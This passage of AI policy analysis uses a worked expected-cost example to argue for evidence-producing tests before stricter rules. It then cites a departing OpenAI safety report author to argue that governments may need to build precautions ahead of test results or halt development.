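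The two groups therefore agree on much of what to do first, because rules that produce evidence can be worthwhile even when the evidence doesn't yet justify stricter rules. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs 100, and preventing it costs 15. The expected loss is 10, so the precaution isn't worth taking. But if a test that costs 1 could show whether the danger is real, a government could pay for the test and take the precaution only when needed. The average cost would be 1 + 0.1 × 15, or 2.5, which is less than the expected loss of 10.

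The example assumes that the test result will arrive in time to take the precaution. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left the company in October 2026, doubts this. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks it is a mistake to assume that companies can fix problems as they appear once AI agents act on their own. If a precaution takes 20 months to build and the test result comes only six months before the precaution is needed, a government that waits for the result will be 14 months late. To avoid this, the government has to start building based on a forecast or be ready to halt development until the precaution exists.
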